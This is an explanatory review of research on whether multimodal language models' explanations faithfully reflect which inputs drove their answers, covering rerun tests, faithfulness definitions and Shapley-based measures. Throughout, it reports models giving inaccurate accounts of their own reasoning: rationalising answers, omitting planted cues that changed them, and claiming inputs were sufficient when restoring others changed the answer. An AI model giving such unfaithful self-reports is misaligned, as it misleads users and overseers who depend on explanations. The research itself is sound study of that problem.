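# Do language models' explanations of multimodal decisions reflect the inputs they used?

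## What a report about separate inputs claims, and when it is faithful

Multimodal language models accept other kinds of input besides written text, such as photographs, video, sound, or signals from sensors worn on the body. Each kind of input is a modality. The most studied of these models are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text. People use multimodal models to make decisions, such as whether an X-ray points to pneumonia, and the models can write an explanation to go with the decision. The explanation often mentions specific inputs, such as a shadow on the scan or a cough recorded in the notes. A modality report is the part of an explanation that describes what a given input showed or how much it mattered.

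Readers want a modality report because they cannot see how the model makes its decision. *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (2025) describes this problem in systems that combine text, audio and video, where users cannot tell which stream the system relied on or how it resolved a conflict between streams. Whether a modality report supplies this information depends partly on how the inputs reach the model.

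### How several inputs reach one text generator

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it converts into lists of numbers. Any other input must be converted into a form the model can process alongside them. Images and sound usually pass through an encoder, a network trained on that kind of data, and then a projector, which maps the encoder's output into the space the model uses for words. *OmniScope* (2026) describes a typical audio-video model with this design. The system cuts the recording into short time windows and places each window's picture and sound tokens side by side. The language model then processes the whole sequence together with the text. *Beyond Omni* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to eight kinds of physical signal, including radar, touch, smell and inertial motion, with one shared language model writing the response.

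Sensor readings can also be written into the prompt as text, in a row of numbers. This needs no new encoder, but *PocketTSLM* (2026) points out that long recordings use up the space the model needs for instructions and output, and that language models often reason poorly over numbers in this form. *LENS* (2025), which presents a system that writes mental-health summaries from sensor data, compares the two methods by training the same language model on the same examples, once with a sensor encoder and once with the readings as text. On questions about single items, overlap with the reference answers was 0.603 with the encoder and 0.172 with text. On whole summaries, clinical agreement hardly differed (0.601 against 0.583).

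A third option is to have other models describe the signals in words. Demirel, Thakkar and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Late Multimodal Sensor Fusion for Activity Recognition*, gave language models captions and labels from audio models, plus a motion classifier's predictions ("walking", "bend over"), and asked what the wearer was doing. When a language model in such a system mentions a sound, it is reporting another model's output. If the audio model mislabels heavy breathing as an animal's snort, the language model can report that label accurately and still be wrong about the sound.

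In each of the designs above, the same generator writes the answer and the report one token at a time, and each token depends on the inputs and the text so far. No separate component records which inputs affected the answer and passes that record to the generator. A model may therefore write "the pulse was high" because of the pulse signal, because a note mentions a racing heart, or because it learned from human writing to mention the pulse when explaining a medical alarm. A model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so this reasoning can affect the answer, unlike a post-hoc explanation, which it writes afterwards.

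In some systems, one model makes the decision and another explains it. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) examined 51,200 reports in which language models put a separate model's prognosis into words, sometimes citing evidence that was absent for the patient. In such a system, an auditor can check the explanation against the model that made the prediction. When one model both decides and explains, the auditor has to rerun it with different inputs or examine its internals.

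### Four claims a report can contain

Suppose a wristband measures its wearer's pulse and motion, and the wearer can type a note. A language model receives all three and decides whether to call for help. At one point, the pulse is 140 beats per minute, the motion sensor detects no movement, and the note reads "my chest feels tight". The model calls for help and explains that it did so because the wearer's pulse was 140 at rest.

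That explanation, or a slightly longer one, could contain four different claims about the pulse, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the alarm case | Evidence that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the input contained | The pulse was 140. | The sensor's recording |
| That it influenced the decision | The pulse helped to bring about the alarm. | A rerun with the pulse removed or altered and the motion and note unchanged |
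| That it would have sufficed alone | The pulse would have raised the alarm without the motion signal or the note. | A rerun with the pulse only |
| What would happen if it changed | At a pulse of 70 there would have been no alarm. | A rerun with a pulse of 70, compared with the predicted answer |

Suppose an engineer does the reruns. The alarm still goes off when the engineer changes the pulse reading to 70 or removes the reading. It goes off with the note alone but not with the pulse alone, and it stops when the engineer replaces the note with "going to bed early". The claim about content is therefore true and the other three are false. The model acted on the note, but its explanation never mentions the note. Checking the pulse reading could not have revealed this, because the reading was correct.

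Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, describes a medical version with a chest X-ray and written notes. A heat map over the lungs and a highlighted word in the notes both look sensible to a clinician, yet the model may have ignored the X-ray and gone by the word alone. Agarwal measures influence as the size of the change in output when a neutral stand-in, such as a blank image, replaces one input:

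Δ = |f(all inputs) − f(all inputs, with the pulse replaced)|

Here f is the model's output, such as its probability of raising the alarm. If that probability is 0.93 with the real pulse and 0.92 with the stand-in, Δ is 0.01, and a report that calls the pulse decisive is wrong about this decision. But Δ depends on the choice of stand-in. For example, the model might treat an empty pulse field as evidence of a loose wristband.

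Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) built these distinctions into the questions they asked VLMs in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*. Their prompts separate describing an input from saying it influenced the answer, and tell the model that finding an input irrelevant is a normal outcome. They also ask the model what it would answer with other inputs. Such a prediction is a stronger commitment than agreeing that an input "mattered", because rerunning the model with inputs removed or restored can prove the prediction wrong.

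Two of Demirel and colleagues' published examples show how easily a claim about what an input contains can be mistaken for a claim about whether it influenced the answer. In both, the wearer was exercising, and the motion classifier's output was similar, mostly standing up and bending over. In one, the audio labels suggested heavy breathing, and the language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered "workout" and explained that the bending and standing fitted weightlifting. In the other, the audio labels suggested an animal, and the model answered "playing with pets" and explained that the bending fitted someone leaning down to a pet. The model cited much the same motion evidence in support of whichever activity the sound favoured. That looks like rationalisation, but the evidence is only suggestive because neither example includes a rerun without the motion input.

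Average accuracy can give readers reason to suspect reports that rely on motion, but it cannot show that a particular report is false. Given one worked example in the prompt, Gemini identified the activity correctly 60% of the time from audio captions alone, 63% with audio labels and motion added, and 13% from motion alone. Guessing among the twelve activities would give about 8%. Motion carried little information overall, but for soccer, motion alone did about as well as captions alone.

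In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that predicting a person's choice and writing a plausible reason for it, even together, do not show that a language model has explained the choice. The same distinction suits modality reports, since a correct description of the pulse shows that the model can describe it, but not that the model used it to decide.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, grounding and accuracy

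In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They complained that researchers often conflated the two, and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge takes it as the real basis of a prediction about reoffending. They also noted that training a text generator on human-written explanations does not guarantee that its explanations are faithful, because the training rewards resemblance to what people write.

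Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules apply directly to modality reports. Human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because raters don't know how the model decided, and if they did, they would not need the explanation. Reference answers cannot measure it either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong decision should expose the error. Helpfulness is also a poor guide. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights revealed nothing about how the system worked.

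They asked for degrees of faithfulness, by task and by type of input, rather than a single verdict on a whole method, because an explanation simplifies and some input will always expose a gap. For the wristband, that means asking how often its pulse reports are faithful, and on what sort of evening.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a more detailed definition with four conditions. The stated steps must be relevant to the answer, so that negating one would make a difference. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning. The account must be complete, disclosing every critical cause, though not necessarily every internal computation. The reasoning must be sound. The alarm report most clearly fails completeness, because it leaves out the note. Barez and colleagues first say soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly,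 but then list it among the jointly necessary conditions. For modality reports, soundness seems better left out, because a model that raises alarms for bad reasons can still report those reasons faithfully.

Perceptual grounding is another separate property, which an explanation has when the things it mentions are present in the input. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, call this perceptual faithfulness and contrast it with behavioral faithfulness. In one of their image examples, a model reasons that a bicycle is yellow and answers "yellow". The bicycle is not yellow, but a bus near it is. They class the reasoning as behaviorally faithful because it agrees with the answer, but perceptually unfaithful because it misdescribes the picture.

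Agreement between reasoning and answer is a weak test, since a model can pass it by writing a justification for an answer it reached some other way. Javadov and colleagues define behavioral faithfulness more strictly, as agreement between a model's stated dependence on its inputs and how its answers change when those inputs change. This report uses their definition from here on. Even this kind of agreement does not reveal the model's internal computation. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that tests on outputs establish self-consistency and not faithfulness proper.

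Li and colleagues focus on grounding partly because it is easier to check and improve, and they hypothesise that behavioral consistency tends to follow from it. That tendency may exist, but the alarm example shows that grounding does not guarantee consistency. Every measurement in that report was correct, and the alarm may have been too, if the wearer did need help. A report can therefore be grounded, plausible and attached to the right decision, yet false about why the model made it. Conversely, "The word *chest* in the note triggered this, and the pulse made no difference" would be faithful but would not reassure a nurse.

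The first evidence that language models write such reports came from text-only systems. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned them. In one set-up, as Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, but their explanations never mentioned it. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Because the experimenters knew what had changed the answer, they could infer that the explanations were unfaithful, which they could not have done by reading the explanations alone. However, Barez and colleagues cite a caution by Zaman and Srivastava that tests which look for a mention of a planted hint can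 overstate unfaithfulness.

Later work extended both lines of research to multimodal models. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) planted cues in both images and text, for example by thickening the box drawn around one object. They found that VLMs mentioned the image cues less often than the text cues. Javadov and colleagues applied the definition of faithfulness to whole inputs, which were images and text in most of their tasks and different camera views in one.

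### When no single input decided

The engineer in the alarm case got a clean result because one input did all the work. Often none does. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, divide the information that two inputs carry about an outcome into redundancy, which both inputs share, uniqueness, which only one holds, and synergy, which appears only when they are combined. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) sets out how the parts add up. With P for pulse, M for motion and A for the alarm, and I for mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits):

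I(P, M; A) = R + U_P + U_M + S

I(P; A) = R + U_P

I(M; A) = R + U_M

R is redundancy, each U is the unique information of one input, and S is synergy. For the wristband, a note reading "my heart is racing" is largely redundant with a pulse of 140. A note reading "I took the wrong pills" is unique because neither sensor could supply that information. Synergy arises between pulse and motion. A pulse of 140 is normal in someone running, and stillness is normal in someone asleep, but a pulse of 140 in someone who is still is a warning sign.

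Liang and colleagues work through simple logical rules that translate easily to the alarm example. Suppose pulse and motion each take one of two values, with all four combinations equally likely. If the alarm sounds whenever the two don't match (a fast pulse at rest or a slow pulse during a run), either sensor alone carries no information about the alarm, but together they determine it, so synergy is 1 bit and everything else is zero. If the alarm instead sounds only for a fast pulse at rest, synergy is 0.5 bits, redundancy is 0.31 bits, and neither sensor provides unique information. The redundancy arises because a slow pulse alone rules out the alarm, and so does movement, so each sensor provides the same partial knowledge.

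These quantities are averages over many cases. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) defines the same three terms by how a prediction changes between one input and both, which is more practical for a single evening's alarm. Applied to the wristband, these definitions show why "which input decided it?" may have no single answer. If the pulse and the note each suffice, removing only one changes nothing, so a removal test finds no influence from either, although the alarm required at least one of them. If the alarm requires both a fast pulse and stillness, removing either can cancel it, and neither suffices alone. "The pulse decided it" and "the stillness decided it" then both pass the influence test and fail the sufficiency test.

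Javadov and colleagues allow the attributions "either", when each input alone reproduces the answer, and "both", when neither does. Shapley values do give one figure per input, but they do so by a rule for dividing credit, which averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. When the right attribution is "either" or "both", a report that names only one input is incomplete, even if everything it states about that input is true.

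We can know how information is spread across the inputs without knowing how the model used it. The pulse and the note may carry the same warning while the model responds only to the note. A report that credits the pulse would then be unfaithful, even though the pulse was a good reason to raise the alarm.

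## Checking a report by removing or restoring an input

In September 2026 Javadov and colleagues used reruns like those in the alarm case to test modality reports systematically. They asked each model what exact answer it would give with a different set of inputs, then gave it those inputs and recorded its answer. The predicted and actual answers come from the same model on the same item, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds right.

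### How the test works

In one task, a model receives two inputs about a film, a plot summary and a poster, and chooses the film's genres from a list of 23. The experimenters use two prompts. The plain prompt asks only for the genres. The report prompt asks for the genres and then for claims about the inputs, all in one response. The experimenters tell the model to settle on its answer first, so the claims are a post-hoc explanation.

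Each run starts in a new context window, because an earlier prompt left in the context could influence the new answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which studies text classification, requires this for the same reason.

A retrospective claim concerns an answer the model has just given with both inputs in front of it. The model states which genres it would have chosen from the plot alone and which from the poster alone. One rule converts these answers into an attribution:

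attribution = the set of inputs whose answer alone matches the joint answer

The attribution is "plot" if only the plot's answer matches, "either" if both answers match, and "both" if neither matches. The experimenters get the stated attribution by applying this rule to the answers the model claims, and the executed attribution by applying it to the answers the model produces in plain runs.

With two inputs, running the plot alone is the same as removing the poster, so one pair of reruns tests both sufficiency and influence. The two tests need separate reruns when there are more inputs. The wristband's pulse, motion and note have seven possible combinations, and a full test would run them all.

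A prospective claim concerns an input the model has not seen. Given only the plot, the model states its genres, then the genres it would choose if it also saw the poster. It also picks one of two statements, that the plot is sufficient to settle the answer or that it is insufficient. Two rates follow:

predicted change = share of items where the claimed answer with the missing input differs from the current answer

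executed change = share of items where the real answer with both inputs differs from the current answer

A model that always repeats its current answer has a predicted change of zero. The experimenters score "insufficient" statements by precision and recall. Precision is the share of these statements after which restoring the input changed the answer. Recall is the share of changed answers for which the model had labeled its input insufficient beforehand. Javadov and colleagues use the term "silent sufficiency failure" for cases where a model labels its input sufficient but changes its answer when the missing input is restored.

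### One film scored by hand

One of the films in the study is *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The answers in this table are hypothetical.

| Inputs shown | Answer to the plain prompt | Answer to the report prompt | Claims in the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plot and poster | Adventure, Mystery, Sci-Fi | Adventure, Sci-Fi | Plot alone: Adventure, Sci-Fi. Poster alone: Sci-Fi. |
| Plot only | Mystery, Sci-Fi | Mystery, Sci-Fi | With the poster: Mystery, Sci-Fi. The plot is sufficient. |
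| Poster only | Adventure, Sci-Fi | Not needed here | None |

According to the model's retrospective report, the plot alone would have produced "Adventure, Sci-Fi", which matches the answer being explained, and the poster alone would not have. The stated attribution is therefore "plot". In the plain runs, the plot alone gives two of the three genres in the joint answer, and the poster alone gives a different two. Neither matches the joint answer, so the executed attribution is "both" and the report overstates the plot's role.

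For the prospective claim, the model is given only the plot and predicts that adding the poster would not change its answer. When given both inputs, it adds Adventure to its answer, so the predicted change is 0 and the executed change is 1. The item is also a silent sufficiency failure, because the model had reported that the plot was sufficient.

The film's reference genres happen to be Adventure, Mystery and Sci-Fi, but the scoring never uses them.

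### What ten models claimed and did

Javadov and colleagues tested ten vision-language models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, and eight open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families with 2 to 35 billion parameters. They chose four tasks, and a good report would look different for each.

- The film task has 625 plot summaries for 300 films. Which input settles the genres varies from film to film.
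- The parity task (384 items) shows a mathematical function as a formula and as a graph, and asks whether it is even, odd or neither. Either form is enough in principle.
- The max-flow task (128 items) shows a network as a table of numbers and as a drawing, and asks how much can flow from one point to another. Again the two forms carry the same information.
- The driving task has 55 multiple-choice questions about traffic scenes. Its two inputs are two sets of three camera images, so it compares views and not modalities.

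Ten models, four tasks and a choice of which input to withhold make 80 settings.

Retrospective claims first. For the eight open-weight models, the attributions on the three tasks that pair text with images were as follows, in percent of items:

| Attribution | Films, stated | Films, executed | Parity, stated | Parity, executed | Max-flow, stated | Max-flow, executed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
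| Text only | 47.5 | 26.5 | 5.5 | 19.3 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
| Image only | 9.1 | 15.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Both | 14.8 | 41.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| Either | 28.5 | 16.1 | 92.1 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 55.6 |

On film items, the models' stated attributions named the plot alone almost twice as often as the attributions derived from the reruns, and rarely named both inputs. Including the two proprietary models barely changes this result. Across all ten models, the stated attribution was "both" on 14.3% of film items, compared with 38% in the reruns.

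The max-flow column shows a different mistake. The table and the drawing describe the same network, so "either" is correct about the problem, but it is often wrong about the model because these models read drawings badly. Text alone beat the image alone in 19 of 20 comparisons across the two mathematical tasks, and the median gap on max-flow was 31.6 percentage points. Gemma 4 E2B, one of the smallest models, solved 71.9% of the networks from the table and 21.9% from the drawing.

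Shares like these can match even when individual reports are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Item-by-item figures are available for the two smallest Gemma models, whose stated and executed attribution agreed on only about 42% of film items and 27% of max-flow items.

The prospective claims were further off. On films, restoring the missing input changed the answer on 70.1% of items in the median setting, while the models predicted a change on 9.6%. The median rate of actual change was 34.4% on max-flow, 28.7% on driving and 7.4% on parity, and the median predicted rate was zero on both max-flow and parity. Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 settings. In the other two, the models predicted no changes and none occurred.

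### Warnings that the input is insufficient

The "insufficient" flag had a median precision of 77.6% on films and a median recall of 13.9%, so in the median setting, about 86% of the answers that changed had come with a report that the input was sufficient. Javadov and colleagues conclude that models recognise insufficiency accurately but seldom report it.

The film figures only weakly support the first half of that conclusion. Most film answers change when the missing input returns, so flags placed at random would also be right most of the time. For the eight open-weight models, the flags beat this base rate by a median of only 6.4 percentage points, and in some settings they did worse than chance. The driving task gives better evidence. Only about 29% of answers changed there, yet the same eight models' flags had a median precision of 100% and a median recall of 47%. On the mathematical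 tasks, the models almost never raised the flag. This is defensible because the missing form adds no information, but it left readers with no warning when a model had misread a drawing.

Larger models were not reliably better at any of this, though they did better at a related skill in text-only research. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to make a small edit to a text that would flip their own classification of it. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But a model editing a film review can pick the strongest change available, such as replacing "terrible" with "great", while a model that has never seen the poster has to estimate how an unknown image would affect its answer.

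Not every model defaults to "nothing would change". In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) planted hints in text prompts and asked models whether removing the hint would change their answer. Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, whether or not the hint had mattered. The far larger Qwen3.5-397B almost never answered yes, and on questions about who was at fault in a personal dispute, it missed every case in which the hint had changed its answer. Both models seem to have given a default reply that depended little on the particular case. The VLMs' low predicted change may also reflect a default reply.

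Most of this evidence concerns images and text, but the reruns work for any input. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) applied them to clips of people speaking. It compared models' judgments of the speaker's sentiment when they had the video, audio and transcript with their judgments when they had only one of these. On clips selected because models follow the words and ignore the speaker's manner, adding the transcript to the muted video cut vision-language models' accuracy by 46 to 53 percentage points. The researchers did not ask the models which input they had used, so these results for sound and video can't be compared with the models' own reports.

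### Driving questions, where reports found the right cameras

The result on the driving task supported the reports. Wang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Answer Come From?*, built the task's questions from scenes filmed by six cameras around a car. Software proposed the camera that had filmed the relevant road user, and annotators checked that its view held the critical evidence and that no other view showed it as directly. Javadov and colleagues divided the cameras into two sets of three without looking at the annotations, so the evidence for each annotated question lies in exactly one set.

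This allows a comparison between two ways of finding the set that mattered, which are accepting the stated attribution and answer reproduction, or checking which set alone yields the joint answer. Across the ten models, the stated attribution named a single set in 291 of 504 usable cases, and that set was the annotated one in 283 (97.3%). Answer reproduction identified a single set in 175 cases, and it was the annotated one in 152 (86.9%). If cases without a single identified set count as misses, the figures fall to 56% for the stated attribution and 30% for answer reproduction. The stated attribution's lead was statistically clear for seven of the ten models, and no model showed a clear difference in the other direction.

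The annotation records where a person would find the answer, so this result does not show that the models know what they relied on. Accuracy was higher with the annotated set than with the other set, so the annotation does mark useful evidence, but a particular answer may not have depended on it.

GPT-5.6 Terra named a single camera set on 65.4% of the annotated questions, and it was always the annotated set. Yet the model scored 85.5% with one set, 90.9% with the other and 94.5% with both. Those scores imply that it chose the same option whichever set it saw on at least 70% of the questions. On at least a third of the annotated questions, therefore, it credited one set when either would have produced its answer. The report described the scene very well but gave a false account of the model's behavior.

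A model may also be able to work out the right cameras from the question alone. The front camera held the evidence for 38 of the 52 annotated questions, so a model that always named the set containing the front camera would be right at least 73% of the time.

The driving task is also an exception to the pattern of overclaiming. The models reported "either" in 207 of the 504 cases, while the reruns gave "either" in 305, so the reports understated how well a single set would do. The task has 55 questions, so one answer is worth 1.8 percentage points, and Javadov and colleagues treat it as a probe, not a main result. The 97.3% and 86.9% come from different subsets of the questions because each method singled out a set on different items.

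Choosing one camera from six is harder than choosing between two halves. When Wang and colleagues tested six models on the single-camera choice, accuracy ranged from 12.6% to 82.6%. They also report that in 192 of 732 trials a model chose the wrong camera but gave the right answer, and they interpret these trials as signs of shortcuts. This interpretation goes too far, because the right answers come from separate runs in which the model received only the correct image. Those answers show that the model could use that image, but not that it answered without it.

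### Could the test itself produce the gap?

Asking a model for a report can change its answer even when the inputs stay the same. Switching from the plain prompt to the report prompt changed the models' genre answers on a median of 59.8% of single-input film items. It also lowered task performance by a median of 3.6 percentage points overall and 18.4 on max-flow with both inputs. The executed change rate compares a report run on one input with a plain run on two, so some of the change it measures might come from the switch of prompt.

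Javadov and colleagues therefore recalculated executed change with the same prompt on both sides. With the plain prompt throughout, it still exceeded predicted change in 60 of the 64 open-weight settings, and with the report prompt throughout, in 63. The switch of prompt does not explain the gap. Setting their figures side by side raises another difficulty, however. All are medians for the open-weight models, in percent of items:

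| Task | Predicted change | Change after restoring the input, plain prompt throughout | Change after switching the prompt, same single input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Films | 8.8 | 60.6 | 59.8 |
| Parity | 0.0 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Max-flow | 0.0 | 26.0 | 17.4 |
| Driving | 0.9 | 26.2 | 19.0 |

On films, rewording the request changed about as many answers as restoring a whole poster or plot. Random variation does not explain this, because the models ran with randomness turned off, and repeating one 41-item condition changed only one or two answers. The answers seem to be fragile. A model that says "the poster would not change my answer" is still wrong when the answer changes. But the 60.6% does not mean that posters and plots contained decisive evidence that often, and Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the restored content from the model's sensitivity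 to any change in its input.

The obvious control is to restore something empty and count the changes, but an empty input can itself affect the model's answers. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced missing pictures with fillers, including all-black and all-white images. In some settings, the fillers lowered accuracy and made the models' confidence a less reliable indicator of whether they were right. A poster from another film would be no more neutral, because it would supply misleading evidence.

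Part of the fragility on films comes from strict scoring, which counts one added genre as a change, as it did for *2001*. Javadov and colleagues rescored the films by overlap, the number of genres two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. When answers with an overlap of at least 0.75 counted as the same, the median gap between executed and predicted change shrank only from 60.1 to 56.5 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.5, it shrank to 20.8 points. The hypothetical *2001* answers overlap by two thirds, so they would count as changed at 0.75 but not at 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 is very lenient, since a model could double its list of genres without registering a change, but even then the gap did not reverse direction in any setting.

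The wording of the prompt matters more. The film and mathematics prompts included an instruction to repeat the answer if the missing input would not alter it, and described this as "the expected answer" in that case. A model might follow this cue without considering the poster. Javadov and colleagues tried four other wordings on the largest dense model in each open-weight family. Deleting the cue raised the median predicted change on films from 10.3% to 32.0%, compared with an executed change of 68.8%. The cue therefore accounts for a good part of the film gap in these two models, but not all of it. Across the alternative wordings, executed change was higher than predicted change in 52 of 64 comparisons, equal in 8 and lower in 4. On max-flow, the median predicted change was zero under every wording.

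A third worry is that the main runs had thinking switched off, so the models wrote no extended chain of thought before answering. Javadov and colleagues switched it off because some models got stuck in loops or ran out of tokens before they answered. They could fairly compare runs with and without thinking only for the two smallest Gemma models. With thinking on, executed change exceeded predicted change in all 16 settings, and the median gap was 40.9 percentage points, compared with 42.1 without thinking.

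Thinking helped in one case, when Gemma 4 E2B saw only the poster. The model called its input insufficient on 56.7% of items, up from 5.9% without thinking, and its recall rose from 6.2% to 58.1% with little loss of precision. The plot is usually a better guide to genre than the poster, so a model that sees only the poster has the best reason to report that something is missing. It is unknown whether a large model that thinks at length would do better still, because GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 ran only with reasoning disabled. This is a sizeable gap, since many people use such models with reasoning on.

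Removing a whole input is also a crude test, because real sensors degrade more often than they fail completely. Javadov and colleagues did not test partial damage, and *Seeing without Looking* (2026) suggests that it could give different results. Seven models fell to near chance on image questions without the image, but lost surprisingly little accuracy when the researchers blacked out part of it or mixed it with noise. A report that the image mattered could therefore pass the removal test even though the model would have given the same answer with much of the image missing.

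Removing an input also cannot show which part of it affected the answer. Given only a film's title, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B reached 93% of the genre score it got with the plot and poster. Posters normally include the title, so if the model reports that a poster's dark colours suggested a thriller, a rerun without the poster can show that the poster mattered, but the model may have recognised the title instead. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a model can compensate for the missing input by using the remaining ones, including any it would otherwise have ignored.

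## Measuring each input's share of an answer and of its explanation

Comparing only the answers from reruns also misses inputs that raised the model's confidence without changing its answer. Shapley values can measure that effect, and they can credit an input even when another could have replaced it. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. For a model, the inputs are the players and the payout is the model's score for an answer, such as its probability.

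### Dividing credit between two inputs

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) discusses a question asking for the capital of Wyoming. The options are Phoenix, Baton Rouge, Honolulu and Cheyenne, and a map highlights Wyoming. People can pick Cheyenne from the question without the map, or from the map and the options without the question.

Let v be the probability that a model gives to Cheyenne. With only the options to go on, the model guesses, so v(neither) = 0.25. Suppose that v(both) = 0.85. If the image comes first, it adds v(image) − v(neither). If it comes after the text, it adds v(both) − v(text). The Shapley value averages the two orders:

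φ_image = ½ [v(image) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(text)]

φ_text = ½ [v(text) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(image)]

Together these always equal v(both) − v(neither), here 0.60. The interaction term measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither)

Three versions of the question, with invented scores, show what these quantities can and can't distinguish. The original is the redundant version. The text-dominated version replaces the map with a photo of grassland. In the synergistic version, the map shows four states, each in a different colour, and the question asks for the capital of the green one, so neither input helps without the other.

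| Version | Image alone | Text alone | φ_image | φ_text | Interaction | Drop if the image is removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-dominated | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Redundant | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| Synergistic | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

In the redundant version, the image adds 0.60 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. In the synergistic version, it adds nothing if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second. The average is 0.30 in both versions, so the Shapley values are identical, although the model needs the image only in the synergistic one. The interaction term distinguishes the two versions and matches the attributions "either" (redundant) and "both" (synergistic) that Javadov and colleagues derive from reruns.

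A negative interaction can still mean either redundancy or conflict. *MultiSHAP* (2025), which computes interactions between single image patches and single words, interprets negative values this way, and *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) gives a similar warning. Suppose each input alone raises the score to 0.55, but together they bring it back to 0.25. The interaction is again −0.60, but these inputs conflict. Distinguishing conflict from redundancy requires looking at the four scores as well as the interaction value.

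### From two inputs to many tokens

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, used Shapley values to measure how much a VLM relies on each modality. They wanted to replace the usual measure, accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it. A model that misreads a picture may answer wrongly both with and without it, and the usual measure then shows no image use even though the picture caused the error. Similarly, in caption matching, a model that rejects a caption about a cat for a photo of a dog will probably reject it for a blank image too, so its accuracy doesn't fall even though it compared the caption with the photo.

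MM-SHAP treats every text token and every image patch as a player:

1. Cut the image into roughly as many patches as there are text tokens.
2. Hide a random subset of players, by swapping text tokens for a mask token and setting the pixels of patches to zero.
3. Record the model's probability for its original output, and repeat with other subsets.
4. Estimate each player's Shapley value φ_j from these runs.
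5. Add up the absolute values for each modality and convert them to shares.

image share = Σ |φ_j| over patches / Σ |φ_j| over patches and text tokens

The values are estimates because there are too many subsets to evaluate them all. For 36 patches and 36 text tokens there are 2⁷² subsets, and the method samples 145 of them (twice the combined number of patches and tokens, plus one).

The share is computed from absolute values, so a patch that lowers the probability of the answer counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount. The share therefore measures the size of an input's effect, and an image share of 40% doesn't mean that the image supported the answer. An even split can also result from either redundancy or synergy, as in the Wyoming example.

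Explanations run to many tokens, and each output token has its own set of Shapley values. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, therefore rescale the values for each output token t and average them:

r_j(t) = φ_j(t) / Σ_i |φ_i(t)|

c_j = average of r_j(t) over all output tokens

The same calculation works for an answer and for an explanation, which makes it possible to compare them.

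### Comparing the answer with the explanation

CC-SHAP makes this comparison token by token. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced it for text-only models. With a_j for the contribution of input token j to the answer, and e_j for its contribution to the explanation, the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

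CC-SHAP = Σ a_j e_j / (√Σ a_j² · √Σ e_j²)

CC-SHAP is 1 when the inputs' contributions to the answer and to the explanation follow the same pattern, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. It can detect differences that modality shares don't show. If an answer depends equally on one word and one patch, and the explanation depends equally on a different word and a different patch, the image share is 50% for both, but CC-SHAP is 0.

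In their 2024 study, Parcalabescu and Frank applied both measures to four VLMs with 7 billion parameters each. All four are now old. The tasks were open questions about pictures, from the VQA and GQA datasets, and choices between a correct caption and an altered one, mostly from a benchmark called VALSE. They used 100 samples per dataset or VALSE subtask. The VQA results, with image shares in percent, were:

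| Model (release) | Image share, answer | Image share, post-hoc explanation | Image share, chain of thought | CC-SHAP, post-hoc | CC-SHAP, chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BakLLaVA (October 2023) | 13 | 37 | 39 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral (January 2024) | 3 | 31 | 29 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna (January 2024) | 11 | 16 | 17 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
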